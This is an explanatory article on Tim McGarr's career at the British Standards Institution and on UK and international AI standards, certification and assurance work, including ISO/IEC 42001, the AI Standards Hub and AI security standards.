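# Tim McGarr and AI standards at BSI

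## McGarr's career at BSI and his digital work before AI

Tim McGarr is AI Market Development Lead at BSI (the British Standards Institution), the UK's national standards body, where he works on new AI assessment services. This is his latest documented title, and it comes from an undated speaker biography that techUK, a trade association for the UK technology industry, published for an event on AI assurance in health and social care. The same web page carries news of a panel on 11 February 2026 and an invitation to a conference on 16 March, so it was online early in 2026, though the event may be older. Before his current job, McGarr was for some years a sector lead responsible for BSI's digital standards, and his subjects included AI and cyber security.

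### BSI as standards body and as business

One side of BSI is the national standards body, which manages the catalogue of British Standards and represents the UK at the international bodies ISO and IEC and at their European counterparts CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. BSI holds this role under a memorandum of understanding with the government rather than a statute. When the two signed an updated version in October 2024, BSI (2024) noted that they had had one for over 40 years. The UK Government and BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) is subject to BSI's Royal Charter.

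The other side sells services, including audits, testing and training. A company can pay BSI to audit its practices against a standard, and receives a certificate if it passes. According to BSI's *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2024* (2024), the organisation has four divisions (Knowledge Solutions, Assurance Services, Regulatory Services and Consulting Services) and no shareholders, so it can reinvest its profits. Knowledge Solutions develops and distributes standards, while Assurance Services provides independent assurance to clients, according to BSI's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* (2025). McGarr's post as sector lead was in Knowledge Solutions. Assessment is closer to the work of Assurance Services, but techUK does not name his current division.

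### How a committee makes a standard

BSI's *Standards Are* (2020) uses the formal definition of a standard from an ISO/IEC guide, which is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here means that no important party keeps up an objection on a point of substance. It does not require a unanimous vote. British Standards include specifications, guides, test methods, codes of practice and management system standards, which deal with how an organisation runs its processes.

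Stakeholder committees write these standards, not BSI's staff (BSI, 2020). A committee can include trade associations, government departments, consumer bodies, certification bodies, enforcement bodies, universities and the people who will use the standard.

The UK committee for AI is ART/1. Gavin Jones, who manages the development of AI and quantum standards at BSI, told Martin Cooper in an interview for BCS, the professional institute for IT, that the committee has around 150 experts. They come from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, government bodies including the National Cyber Security Centre, and more than 40 smaller firms. The committee "mirrors" the international committee on AI and its European equivalent, which means that its members first agree a UK view and then take it into the international drafting.

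Jones also described the stages of developing a standard. The experts identify a gap, agree what the new standard should cover, and draft the text, which can take nine months or more. Anyone may then comment on the draft for two months, and the committee discusses every comment. After another two months for a ballot and then a final edit, each national body publishes the standard. Organisations can choose whether to use it. Jones attributed the slow pace mainly to the need for consensus, and for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, 38 countries contributed content.

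BSI has a quicker product, the Publicly Available Specification (PAS). A sponsor, often a group of leading firms in an industry, commissions the document, and a steering group oversees the text. BSI's *Standards development briefing* gives the time to publication as a matter of months, but the best documented PAS of McGarr's career took longer.

### What a sector lead does

A sector lead works a level above the committees. McGarr's job was "the direction and development" of a group of standards areas, a phrase that recurs in his biographies. The AI Standards Hub, a partnership of BSI and two other UK institutes, describes his healthcare counterpart as driving the growth and strategic direction of a portfolio. According to an OECD profile of David Cuckow, BSI's Director of Digital, Cuckow's team works on global strategy for digital standards and engages with the industries and government departments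 that have a stake in them.

Jones, as a standards development manager, looks after particular committees, including ART/1 and others on quantum technologies, industrial data, accessibility and trustworthy software, and helps their experts get texts through the stages. A sector lead works mainly at an earlier point, asking whether a new technology needs standards at all and, if so, what kind, how soon and who must be involved. The two jobs overlap, since Jones also scans the market for openings and promotes the finished standards.

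### The career in order

McGarr has worked at BSI since 2009. According to techUK, he previously spent five years in the strategy department of LexisNexis, the legal publisher, and before that worked as a management consultant and an internal consultant. He has an MBA from HEC in Paris. None of this background is technical, which fits a job that consists largely of strategy and persuasion.

McGarr's role in his first years at BSI is unclear. The earliest public document to name him seems to be *Distributed Ledger Technologies/Blockchain* (Deshpande, Stewart and colleagues, May 2017), which lists him as BSI's contact for the research but gives no job title. By 8 October 2019 he was Digital Sector Lead, the title BSI (2019) used when quoting him in a press release. In about 2021, BSI's *Cybersecurity state of play*, a blog post based on a webinar he had co-hosted, listed him as Sector Lead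 for the Digital area within Knowledge Solutions. BSI's *The Digital World* (2021), the programme for a conference on 25 November 2021, describes his role in nearly the same words.

He kept the post for at least another year. McGarr signed *Safety, security and resilience in trustworthy AI*, an article for the AI Standards Hub, as Sector Lead (Digital). The article is undated, but the Hub opened only in October 2022. BSI (2025) listed Laura Bishop, Digital Sector Lead, AI & Cyber Security, among the speakers at its 2025 standards conference. AI and cyber security are the two fields that techUK singles out in McGarr's old remit. He therefore probably changed jobs between late 2022 and 2025, but BSI does not seem to have announced the move.

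### The 2017 study of blockchain standards

A blockchain, such as the one Bitcoin runs on, is a kind of distributed ledger, a record of transactions that many parties each keep a copy of. They add entries by agreement, without a central record keeper. In 2016 ISO set up a technical committee, ISO/TC 307, to consider standards for the technology. Standards Australia led it, 17 countries including the UK took part, and another 17 observed. The committee first met in Sydney in April 2017.

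BSI would represent the UK there. In January 2017 it commissioned RAND Europe, a not-for-profit research organisation, to find out what British users of the technology wanted from standards, which sectors could benefit most and who should work together on them. BSI planned to use the findings in its own strategy and in the ISO discussions. McGarr was involved on behalf of BSI, and Deshpande and colleagues thanked him and a BSI colleague, Emelie Bratt, for advice and feedback throughout the project. The four authors all worked for RAND and did not attribute any finding to him.

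The researchers had six weeks. They searched Google Scholar and Google for academic papers, policy documents and consultancy reports from 2006 onwards, then followed up references in the ones they chose. In February and March they interviewed 14 people from industry, academia, government and trade bodies, 13 by telephone for 45 minutes to an hour and one by email. One quotation in the report is labelled as coming from a fifteenth interviewee, without explanation. The researchers then held an internal workshop to compare the literature with the interviews. Academics from University College London, Imperial College London and Cambridge advised them throughout the project.

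Deshpande and colleagues found that people used "blockchain" and "distributed ledger" interchangeably, or associated "blockchain" only with Bitcoin. Dozens of competing systems had their own protocols and could not exchange data. Firms with large existing IT systems could not tell whether switching would save them money, and it was unclear who would be liable if a shared ledger failed.

Standards looked most useful for interoperability, the ability of one ledger to exchange data with another. Eight of the interviewees raised it, and one expected banks to have tens of thousands of ledgers that would all need to connect. But the researchers added that nobody had yet established how much interoperability the market needed.

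The researchers thought the community could work on terminology first. Five interviewees wanted agreed definitions, although companies already selling blockchain products had their own and might not give them up. Work on security, privacy, data governance and interoperability could follow in the medium to long term, once the terms were agreed. Standards might also help with user identity, provided somebody first settled which identities were meant and what the checks were for. In trades such as pharmaceuticals and diamonds, standards might support the tracking of goods from their origin, but that use had not got beyond small pilots, and the researchers wanted more evidence before anyone discussed standards for it.

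They thought it was too early to standardise the technical core (block sizes, data storage formats and communications protocols) because the technology was still changing and a standard might lock in the wrong design. One interviewee accepted high-level standards on how systems interact but did not want any on how many characters a field should hold. Others thought industry should settle such matters itself.

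The interviewees were generally cautious about timing. Eight thought more time might be needed before anyone could say which uses to prioritise. One complained of too much hype, while another thought the time had already come. Deshpande and colleagues recommended a "measured approach" but warned that a strategy that came too late would also miss its chance.

The study stated that its reading was not a systematic review. It presented the interviews as something like an audit of perceptions, its list of priorities as neither exhaustive nor definitive, and its timelines as indicative. It also deliberately left out detailed technical questions, so its finding about technical standards reflects informed market opinion, not an examination of the technology.

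Later work on the standards matched the advice on sequence. BSI's slides of September 2020 show the international vocabulary standard at its final draft while a report on use cases was still at an earlier stage. ISO published the vocabulary that year, according to StandICT.eu's *Update on core standards for DLT*, and soon began to revise it. The current British edition, BSI's *Blockchain and distributed ledger technologies. Vocabulary* (2025), dates from 31 May 2025. The UK contributes to this work through its own committee, described in BSI's *DLT/1*. The order of the work is weak evidence that the RAND study or McGarr influenced it, because new standards committees commonly begin with vocabulary and the UK was one of many participants.

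### PAS 499 and the law on online payments

RAND's list included the identity of users, and BSI was already working on a document about identity, though not about blockchain. It had begun PAS 499 in May 2016 with the MIDAS Alliance, a group formed to develop a common approach to online identity with BSI. Biometric Update's *BSI developing new standard for enhanced identity and authentication online* reported that supporters thought nine months might be enough, but the work took more than three years. Huntswood, a consultancy that helped write the document, gives the publication date as 11 July 2019, while the catalogue entry at the German standards body, DIN's *Code of practice for digital identification and strong customer authentication* (2019), gives 31 July. BSI issued its press release on 8 October.

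The law behind the published version was the EU's Second Payment Services Directive, or PSD2. It requires "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments, which means the customer has to pass at least two independent checks, drawn from something they know (a password), have (a phone) or are (a fingerprint). Firms had to comply with the detailed rules by 14 September 2019, although the UK's Financial Conduct Authority let them ask for an extension. Huntswood told its readers that any acceptable plan for an extension would include adopting PAS 499. Huntswood was also offering advice on the code, so this claim is best read as a sales pitch.

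PAS 499 is a code of practice for organisations with obligations under PSD2 and related regulations. Under the code, a firm has to establish that an identity is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it, enrol that person, and recognise them when they return. The code also covers customers who authorise somebody else to act for them, the balance between security and ease of use, and models for judging how risky a login or payment is. It applies to opening and managing accounts online, to payments by phone or computer, and to the retailers, banks and third parties that handle them.

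BSI excluded from PAS 499 contactless payments with plastic cards, transactions between connected devices in the "internet of things", digital currencies, and the details of payment devices and terminals. The code therefore doesn't cover bitcoin payments, the best-known use of the technology in the RAND study. Finextra's *BSI publishes code of practice for digital identification and strong customer authentication* explains that "identification" in PAS 499 means linking a known identity to a person, whereas in biometric standards it means searching a database to find out who a face or fingerprint belongs to.

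Annexes work through common situations. Huntswood mentions cases that help firms deal with customers who are disabled, homeless or without a bank account. There is also advice on organisation, including committees and procedures for reassessing cyber threats.

A code of practice makes recommendations, and following one is not the same as complying with the law. When the banking trade body UK Finance endorsed the text, lead author Andrew Churchill of the MIDAS Alliance said that it gave guidelines on what organisations might consider beyond the regulatory minimum. He also saw uses for them outside financial services, and Huntswood suggested age checks as an example. BSI's *Code of practice for digital identification and strong customer authentication* has a narrower scope, covering only organisations affected by PSD2 and related rules.

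Other people did most of the work on PAS 499. Huntswood describes public meetings with hundreds of participants, and smaller committees with members from government, payments, technology and consumer groups. BSI put the draft through peer and public review. Keiran Millard of BSI spoke for the project when it began, and Identity Week's *BSI developing online identity standard* quoted Millard alongside Churchill. At the end of the project, McGarr told organisations in the press release that the code would help them build a system that "supports legal and regulatory requirements". The release's argument about cybercrime is almost identical to a sentence Churchill had used at the start. There is no record of what McGarr did, if anything, during the years of drafting.

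### From cyber security to AI

Specialists supplied the technical content in both projects, and McGarr's visible role was peripheral to that work. He was involved in the blockchain project before any standard existed, on the side that paid for the research and would use it. For PAS 499, he presented the finished document to firms that might adopt it.

McGarr's work on cyber security as a sector lead included tracking demand for standards and bringing people together. The blog from a webinar he hosted with Mike Edwards, a BSI tutor, starts with ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security, and the 40 or so more detailed standards around it. It then describes new sources of demand. Construction had gone digital within about five years, and connected and autonomous vehicles had created new security problems for carmakers and their suppliers. Privacy law had created further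 needs, and BSI had standards in use or in preparation for several of them. McGarr chaired the conference in November 2021, opening and closing the day. BSI brought in speakers from Thales, Cisco, the Federation of Small Businesses, the Information Commissioner's Office and two universities. One session covered small firms, which do not always have the resources of larger ones, and another covered emerging topics such as digital identity.

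BSI's biography of McGarr at the foot of that blog, from about 2021, lists AI among the "newer digital standards areas" in his charge, along with cyber security and virtual and augmented reality. He may have been responsible for AI earlier, since the 2019 press release gave only his title, Digital Sector Lead. He appears never to have explained publicly how he came to take it on. The simplest explanation is that his sector covered new digital technologies, including AI.

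## Research and writing for the AI Standards Hub

Two blog posts for the AI Standards Hub are the fullest record of McGarr's views on AI. Both are about a research theme that BSI led for the Hub, and he chaired a webinar on the same subject between the two posts.

### Why the government backed the Hub

The UK government announced the Hub on 12 January 2022 as the first step in delivering its ten-year National AI Strategy. According to the government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, ministers wanted the UK to contribute more to global technical standards for AI. They expected the Hub's work to complement "pro-innovation" regulation and to boost investment now that the UK had left the EU. There was also a practical reason to work on standards, which can supply the agreed basis needed to verify an AI system.

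The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, led the pilot and brought its research on AI's effects on society. BSI brought its knowledge of how committees write standards. The third partner, the National Physical Laboratory, is the UK's measurement institute and works on ways to measure confidence in AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) inherited the project from another department, set its strategic direction and contributed about £1.3 million. The AI Standards Hub maintains a searchable database of standards and policies, holds events and forums, provides training, and conducts research.

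After its partners consulted more than 100 stakeholders, the Hub chose "trustworthy AI" as the theme for its first six months. The AI Standards Hub's *Introducing the Hub's work programme on Trustworthy AI* distinguishes trustworthiness from trust, since people can trust a technology that is not trustworthy. Stakeholders had asked for work on specific topics, so the partners picked three: transparency and explainability; safety, security and resilience; and the measurement of uncertainty in a model's outputs.

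BSI led on safety, security and resilience, as Gill Jackson, who was a senior research manager there, confirms in *Exploring safe, secure, resilient, and trustworthy AI*. BSI planned to ask how far established product safety and cyber security standards would serve for AI, and to look at particular risks such as model stealing and model drift, in which a system's performance changes over time. Its staff also opened a discussion thread on the Hub's website. They reported from their early research that it was hard to say who would be liable when an automated vehicle failed. The AI Standards Hub's *Safety, security and resilience* shows one reply, from somebody who recommended a government study of AI in consumer products.

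### The evaluation of the pilot

The pilot ran from October 2022 to March 2023, and DSIT commissioned Oxford Information Labs, an independent consultancy, to evaluate it. Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023), in *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, called the pilot "widely successful". They drew on a survey of the Hub's users, 16 interviews with users, a questionnaire for DSIT and the three partners, and the partners' own monitoring reports. DSIT, which had funded the Hub, ran the survey and the interviews itself.

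The most reliable figures for the Hub are counts of activity. By April 2023, 869 people had created accounts on the website. The database held 346 standards, and users had searched it more than 6,000 times. Thirteen events drew a total of 801 live attendees, and 71 people from 25 regulatory bodies attended a forum for regulators. These figures show interest in a subject that few people follow, though creating an account or running a search takes much less involvement than taking part in a committee.

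The survey is much weaker, with only 29 respondents, about 3% of account holders. The evaluators reported that nearly 70% of respondents thought the Hub was already helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards. Of the 25 people who answered that question, 17 agreed (68%), five were neutral and three disagreed. They rated their agreement from 1 to 10, and the evaluators counted any score of 6 or above as positive, so some of the 17 may have agreed only slightly.

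Taylor and colleagues print the same survey statement about the Hub's international influence twice, once with 67% agreement among 24 people and once with 56% among 25. One of these results probably belongs to a neighbouring question about markets or policy. The summary gives only the higher figure. The evaluators advised caution because a few answers could swing the percentages and disengaged users were less likely to reply.

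The interviews are more useful for explaining why people wanted the Hub. Interviewees described the world of standards as "impenetrable" to outsiders, and one complained of "very boring documents" and of standards bodies that did nothing to introduce newcomers. They liked the training and the database. Most said they could not judge whether the Hub had led anyone to adopt a standard, which is reasonable after six months.

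The main criticism was that neither DSIT nor the partners knew how the Hub would be funded after the pilot. The partners said this uncertainty had kept them from setting long-term goals. DSIT wanted them to find other funders and take full ownership, but the partners hoped the government would keep contributing. Taylor and colleagues recommended spending the next six months on a plan for the following two to three years.

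Other complaints were that civil society groups were not much involved, interest clustered around London, and discussions seldom led to joint projects. Users asked for material for non-specialists and particular industries, and for practical advice on using a standard. They were also unsure whether they were meant to take part in international standards work. The partners' performance measures had no targets, so the evaluators could not compare the results with expectations.

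The Hub did continue. It held its second global summit in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, according to the Hub's *Building confidence in AI* (2026).

Taylor and colleagues list a "discovery workshop" on safe, secure and resilient AI among the pilot's events, but do not say who at BSI ran it. Sahar Danesh spoke for BSI when the Hub's partners discussed the evaluation at a BSI event that October, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Shaping trust in AI for all* (2023). Most of the evidence of McGarr's part in the Hub comes from what he signed and chaired.

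### McGarr's first post

*Safety, security and resilience in trustworthy AI* introduces BSI's theme to the Hub's members. It probably dates from the winter of 2022–23, since McGarr mentions a workshop on shaping ISO/IEC standards that fits the 11 January event described in the AI Standards Hub's *Towards transparent and explainable AI* (2023).

McGarr says that users of AI need to be able to trust every layer of the technology. Systems gain that trust by accurately and consistently showing characteristics such as safety, security and resilience. Standards help, but he says they are not enough. Trustworthy AI also needs research programmes to solve technical problems, as well as metrics and risk assessment to measure and evaluate how trustworthy a system is.

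He does not explain why. One plausible reason is that a committee can write that developers must test whether a system resists manipulation, but the clause is of little use until somebody has invented a good test. His concession is notable because his job was to develop standards, and it matches the structure of the Hub, where a research institute and a measurement laboratory worked alongside BSI.

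McGarr described the AI standards in development, including ISO/IEC 42001, as "only starting to address" safety, security and resilience. He said existing IT standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for cyber security, covered many of these issues, but he thought it likely that "we will need a bespoke version of 27001 for the AI domain".

The forecast is the most specific claim in either post, but he gives hardly any argument for it. He names no attack on an AI system that ISO/IEC 27001 would miss, and doesn't say whether he means a separate standard or an addition to the existing one. BSI's own research only partly supported the forecast. Jackson's interviewees felt that AI should be treated like any other digital topic in cyber security standards, but she also noted dangers specific to AI, such as stickers on a stop sign that mislead a self-driving car, or make-up that defeats facial recognition.

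Toward the end of the post, McGarr points to international cooperation, including discussions at the G7 and G20 and a joint US-UK declaration on AI research, under which the two governments intended to discuss tools for measuring and evaluating AI. He then invites readers to describe their experience of buying or building AI systems, and to suggest standards and problems for BSI to look at.

### The webinar of March 2023

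BSI presented its first findings at an online event on 23 March 2023, from 2:00 to 3:30 pm. The AI Standards Hub's *Enabling trustworthy AI* (2023) gives this date, as does BSI's *Explore evolving good practice for enabling trustworthy AI* (2023), a listing of professional training events. The Hub's page lists David Cuckow among the speakers but not McGarr. However, BSI's agenda has McGarr giving the ten-minute introduction and chairing the closing 40 minutes of discussion and questions. BSI's *Explore Trustworthy AI*, the page for the recording, also lists McGarr and not Cuckow, so the plan probably changed.

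Two speakers came from the Standards Council of Canada. Jacquelyn MacCoon described its pilot of certification against ISO/IEC 42001, which was under way months before the standard came out. Tom Lebrun spoke about the launch of a Canadian group on AI and data standards. Wael Diab, who chaired the ISO/IEC committee on AI, covered trustworthy AI in the international standards. David Filip, who led the committee's working group on trustworthiness, spoke about moving from transparent systems to verifiable ones.

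Jackson presented BSI's research on helping industry to implement safe, secure and resilient AI. In a blog post the same year, she wrote that participants found safety the hardest of the three terms to define, because it could refer to how a firm deploys a system or to what happens as a result. She gave an example from an American insurer, where a model had picked up a correlation between postcodes and risk, and people in some areas got worse credit scores and could not get loans. Resilience was also difficult to define. Participants wanted a system to give consistent outputs, but the word could also apply to the organisation and the people around it.

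### McGarr's second post

McGarr's second post draws on the same programme of interviews and workshops. The AI Standards Hub announced it in a newsletter as "Emerging successes in a standards-based approach to AI". The newsletter also mentions a consumer congress in Nairobi "earlier this month", which Gupta (2023), in *Fair, Safe and Sustainable*, dates to 6–8 December 2023. The post therefore appeared by the end of that month, and it still calls ISO/IEC 42001 "forthcoming". It now has a different title, and the byline gives McGarr's later job, AI Market Development Lead. Somebody may have updated the byline when the title changed, so it doesn't show when he took that job.

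In *Standards as a foundation for success with AI*, McGarr writes that shared vocabulary was among the successes stakeholders reported most often at a January workshop. An interviewee from a large telecoms company said that standard terms helped both the teams that build AI systems and the teams that buy them. Another said that agreed definitions had made communication along the supply chain much more efficient. Someone at a software company had trouble finding "a better-informed buyer" who knew the standards and the evidence that supports them.

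Larger organisations had been writing their own rules for developing and buying AI. One business interviewee used standards as a "check step" to make sure everything was done. Another, at a big corporation, was looking forward to using ISO/IEC 42001 to join up his company's existing practices. A regulator suggested that such internal rules might be why "we aren't seeing any real-world issues".

Interviewees also had trouble finding the standards they needed because they did not know which terms to search for. McGarr recommends starting with ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053, which set out the basic terms and a framework for describing machine-learning systems. To help, BSI also planned to try "solution packs" for common uses of AI, case studies, and more context in the search results on sites such as the Hub's.

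The interviewees described how standards had helped them, or how they hoped standards would. McGarr built on this to argue that formal standards give a firm a framework for its own rules. In his account, the firm's buyers then know what to ask, sellers face clearer requirements, and demand grows for demonstrably safer and more secure systems. He also claims that this inspires confidence inside and outside the firm, citing the accountancy body ACCA's use of ISO/IEC 27001, an example from cyber security. This sequence is plausible, but none of the interviewees he quotes had seen all of it happen.

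McGarr removed the names of people and companies because he had promised anonymity, which is normal in this kind of research and may have made people franker. But he also leaves out how many people BSI interviewed, how it chose them and what it asked. People who agree to talk to a standards body about standards are likely to be interested in them already, and he quotes nobody who tried a standard and gave it up. The interviews are good evidence that some organisations find a common vocabulary useful, and of how it helps them, but not of how widespread this experience is or whether the systems became any safer.

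The regulator's remark deserves particular caution because it was a guess, and because the regulator credited firms' internal rules, not published standards. It is also hard to reconcile with Jackson's account of people who could not get loans, though her case was American and the regulator may have meant only the UK.

The most convincing result is that people had trouble finding standards. BSI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and the Hub's evaluators had heard similar complaints in interviews that DSIT conducted. The Hub's database was already open when McGarr wrote, so a catalogue was evidently not enough for people who did not know the vocabulary.

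### Has AI got its own ISO/IEC 27001?

Auditors can certify an organisation against the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001. McGarr's forecast most naturally means that a bespoke version would let them do the same for the security of AI. Two standards published since the forecast come close to this in different ways.

The first is EN 304 223, from the European telecoms standards body ETSI. It began as a code of practice on AI cyber security that DSIT wrote, drawing on joint guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart. ETSI turned the code's principles into a technical specification and then a European standard. Hall, writing for DSIT in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, says the standard consists of "clear, testable requirements" for developers, operators and the people who look after data. BSI and the Hub helped gather comments on the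 draft, and the Hub hosted a consultation session on 6 November 2025.

ETSI released the standard that December, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, and ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* lists 13 principles across five phases of a system's life. The threats it addresses include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model will read. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists no EU directive or regulation for it, which suggests that firms adopt it by choice.

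EN 304 223 therefore contains requirements, as ISO/IEC 27001 does, but they are baseline requirements for securing AI models and systems, not a management system for the whole organisation. In January 2026 ETSI was still working on a companion specification for assessing compliance with them, according to ChatAI's *ETSI Releases New European Standard to Strengthen AI Cybersecurity*.

The other standard, ISO/IEC 27090, appears from its number to be more closely related to ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026. It informs organisations about threats specific to AI and describes how to detect and mitigate them. Work on it began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, so it was probably already in progress when McGarr made his forecast. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) records that a committee on security controls is responsible for it in the UK,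 rather than the AI committee, ART/1.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each. They include model stealing and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether particular data was used to train a model. ISO27001security complains that the text largely ignores accidents, design flaws and insider threats, and does not cover people who misuse AI to attack others. The standard contains guidance but no requirements, so a firm can follow it but cannot be certified against it.

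ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, and firms can get accredited certificates for it, as UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, explains. However, it covers AI management in general, of which security is only one part.

McGarr was right that AI would need security standards of its own. His phrase "a bespoke version of 27001" most naturally means a certifiable management system for AI security. None seems to have appeared, though he set no date and one could still come. What has been published so far better fits the layered model that BSI's *Can standards help realize the promise of AI?* describes, in which ISO/IEC 42001 is the base and organisations add technical standards on particular subjects as they need them. ISO/IEC 27090 already works partly in this way, because its advice on dealing with threats draws on ISO/IEC 42001.

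## Developing AI assessment services

According to techUK, McGarr's current job is to investigate new AI markets and deliver new AI assessment services. As a sector lead, he worked on standards, which anyone can buy and follow without telling BSI. An assessment is a paid service for one customer, so investigating new markets involves finding out who would buy one and what they would want it to prove.

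The post is in BSI's Regulatory Services division, according to *What is AI assurance in practice* (2025), an article by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The article reports a panel on which McGarr spoke. ICAEW's *AI Assurance Conference* (2025) dates the event to 19 May 2025, so he had probably changed jobs by that spring.

On a panel with McGarr, Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute said that "AI assurance" had no fixed definition. McGarr said that BSI usually prefers the term "conformity assessment", which it divides into testing for products, such as medical devices, and certification for organisations. BSI was already certifying organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, which he called the most widely used AI standard, though the article reporting his remarks gives no figures.

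### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

In *Prepare for ISO 42001*, a BSI webinar for firms that want a certificate, Moshayedi (2024) says the standard has ten clauses, and 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and follow the same pattern as the standards for quality and information security.

An organisation first decides what its management system will cover by identifying which of its activities involve AI, where the system applies and who is responsible. BSI (2024) treats this as the scope of the certificate. A company might include the team that builds its products and leave out the chatbot in its personnel department. Senior managers then have to provide people and money, issue an AI policy and assign roles.

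The organisation next identifies what could go wrong with its AI, analyses and evaluates each risk, and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept it. It then selects suitable controls, which cover areas such as data quality, a system's effects on people, its life cycle from design to monitoring, and relations with suppliers and customers.

The organisation documents all this and runs its AI work accordingly. It carries out an internal audit to check whether the arrangements work, and managers review the results. When something goes wrong, staff look for the root cause, correct it and monitor the correction. Moshayedi advises firms to begin with a gap analysis, which compares what they already do with what the standard requires.

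The standard applies to any kind of AI, from logistic regression, an old statistical method, to generative models. It leaves many decisions to the organisation. Gavin Jones told Cooper that firms can combine accepted frameworks, other international standards and their own experience when they set up processes for risk or data quality. Two certified firms may therefore test their products in different ways.

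### What auditors check, and who checks them

An auditor from a certification body compares the organisation's arrangements with the requirements and looks for evidence that staff follow them. If the rules require a named manager to approve every release, the auditor can ask to see the approvals. The audit starts with documents, and Moshayedi lists poor documentation among the common pitfalls, along with weak management support and a badly chosen scope. He also warns against "certification tunnel vision", where a firm treats the certificate as the only goal.

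Accreditation matters because anyone can set up as an auditor. McGarr described it to the accountants as a system for checking the quality of testing and certification by bodies such as BSI. In the UK, UKAS does this by assessing whether a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent.

Certification bodies already had a general standard for auditing management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). The main addition concerns auditors' knowledge, because someone who can audit a quality system may know little about training data or the ethics of automated decisions. The standard also covers independence and confidentiality and gives a basis for accrediting UK certification bodies, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*. Esther Mallowah,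 who chaired McGarr's panel and belongs to BSI's AI committee, called the standard a helpful tool but noted that no comprehensive framework for AI assurance exists.

Certification began before these checks were in place. When McGarr spoke in May 2025, UKAS had not accredited anybody to certify AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 was still two months from publication. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September, and in November BSI announced that it was the first certification body UKAS had accredited for the work. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* adds that BSI also holds accreditation from the Dutch body, the Raad voor Accreditatie. A certificate from around May 2025 therefore had less outside checking than one issued now, unless the Dutch accreditation already covered it.

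### An example: software for a hospital

Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells a hospital software for finding lung tumours on scans. Under its own rules, the company must test each new version on 1,000 old scans, 200 of which show a tumour, and its medical director may release the version only if it finds at least 85% of the tumours. The latest version found 176, or 88%, and the director signed the release.

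The auditor can confirm that the rule exists, that the company ran the test and kept the results, and that the right person signed. BSI (2026) lists a control in ISO/IEC 42001 for verification and validation, so an auditor has reason to ask about testing, but the auditor does not repeat the company's tests. The company also chose the 85% figure itself, since the standard does not set one, so a competitor that accepted 75% might hold the same certificate.

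Suppose the hospital's scanners are older than those used for the 1,000 test scans, and the software finds only 70% of tumours there. The company may still have followed all its procedures. Its management system should help once the hospital complains, because somebody has to investigate and correct the failure, and that is a good reason to prefer a certified supplier. But the hospital could not have learned the 70% figure from the certificate. It needed a test on scans from its own machines and patients. Szpruch said at the ICAEW conference that nobody can evaluate a system without knowing exactly where it will be used.

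BSI makes the same distinction. Its slides (BSI, 2026) compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU's AI Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk AI to design, verify and validate each system. The slides describe the equivalent part of ISO/IEC 42001 as "process-level requirements", with controls that the organisation selects. BSI assesses medical devices that contain AI separately. It completed its 50th such assessment in June 2025, and the products have ranged from MRI technology to dental software. The hospital in the example would want to see the result of such an assessment and the scope of the company's certificate, which might not include the tumour software.

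McGarr distinguishes between assessing organisations and testing products. For products, BSI sells a service that examines an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended. For some of this work, it uses automated tools from Citadel AI, a Japanese company, and measures performance with metrics defined in technical standards. Such testing is less developed than certification. In *The AI assurance gaps nobody is talking about*, a talk to a security conference in Melbourne, Robinson (2026) argued that organisations are getting certified to ISO/IEC 42001 while independent assurance of what deployed models do "barely exists yet".

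### McGarr's appearances for BSI

McGarr's biography was written for a techUK event on healthcare. The programme had a keynote on building trust through assurance, a panel on progress in the industry, demonstrations, and a closing discussion of what the NHS should require. The speakers included McGarr, the AI assurance lead at DSIT, and people from IBM and KPMG. techUK planned to use the event for a paper on how particular sectors use AI. It was already drawing on a report on sector-specific assurance when it advertised a panel for February 2026, so the healthcare event probably took place before then. There seems to be no published account of what McGarr said.

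The February panel was at the India AI Impact Summit, which ran in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to Brookings (2026). The summit was the fourth in an international series that began in the UK in 2023. techUK and BSI hosted the panel on 17 February under the title "Global AI Assurance & Standards: From Principles to Proof". After a presentation by Carsten Maple of the University of Warwick and the Alan Turing Institute, McGarr joined Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, and Raj Bharat Patel of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. techUK had said beforehand that BSI would share what it had learned from certification around the world.

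techUK's write-up, *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), reports the discussion as a whole and attributes no remarks to McGarr. Someone compared AI governance to the brakes on a car, which let the driver go faster. Another idea was "assurance and evidence as a product", in which a supplier would prepare proof of responsible practice and offer it with the system before a customer or regulator asked for it. This is close to McGarr's earlier argument about informed buyers, but it is unclear whether he raised it. The discussion also covered responsibility along the supply chain and the need to test systems at scale in real use as well as at the design stage.

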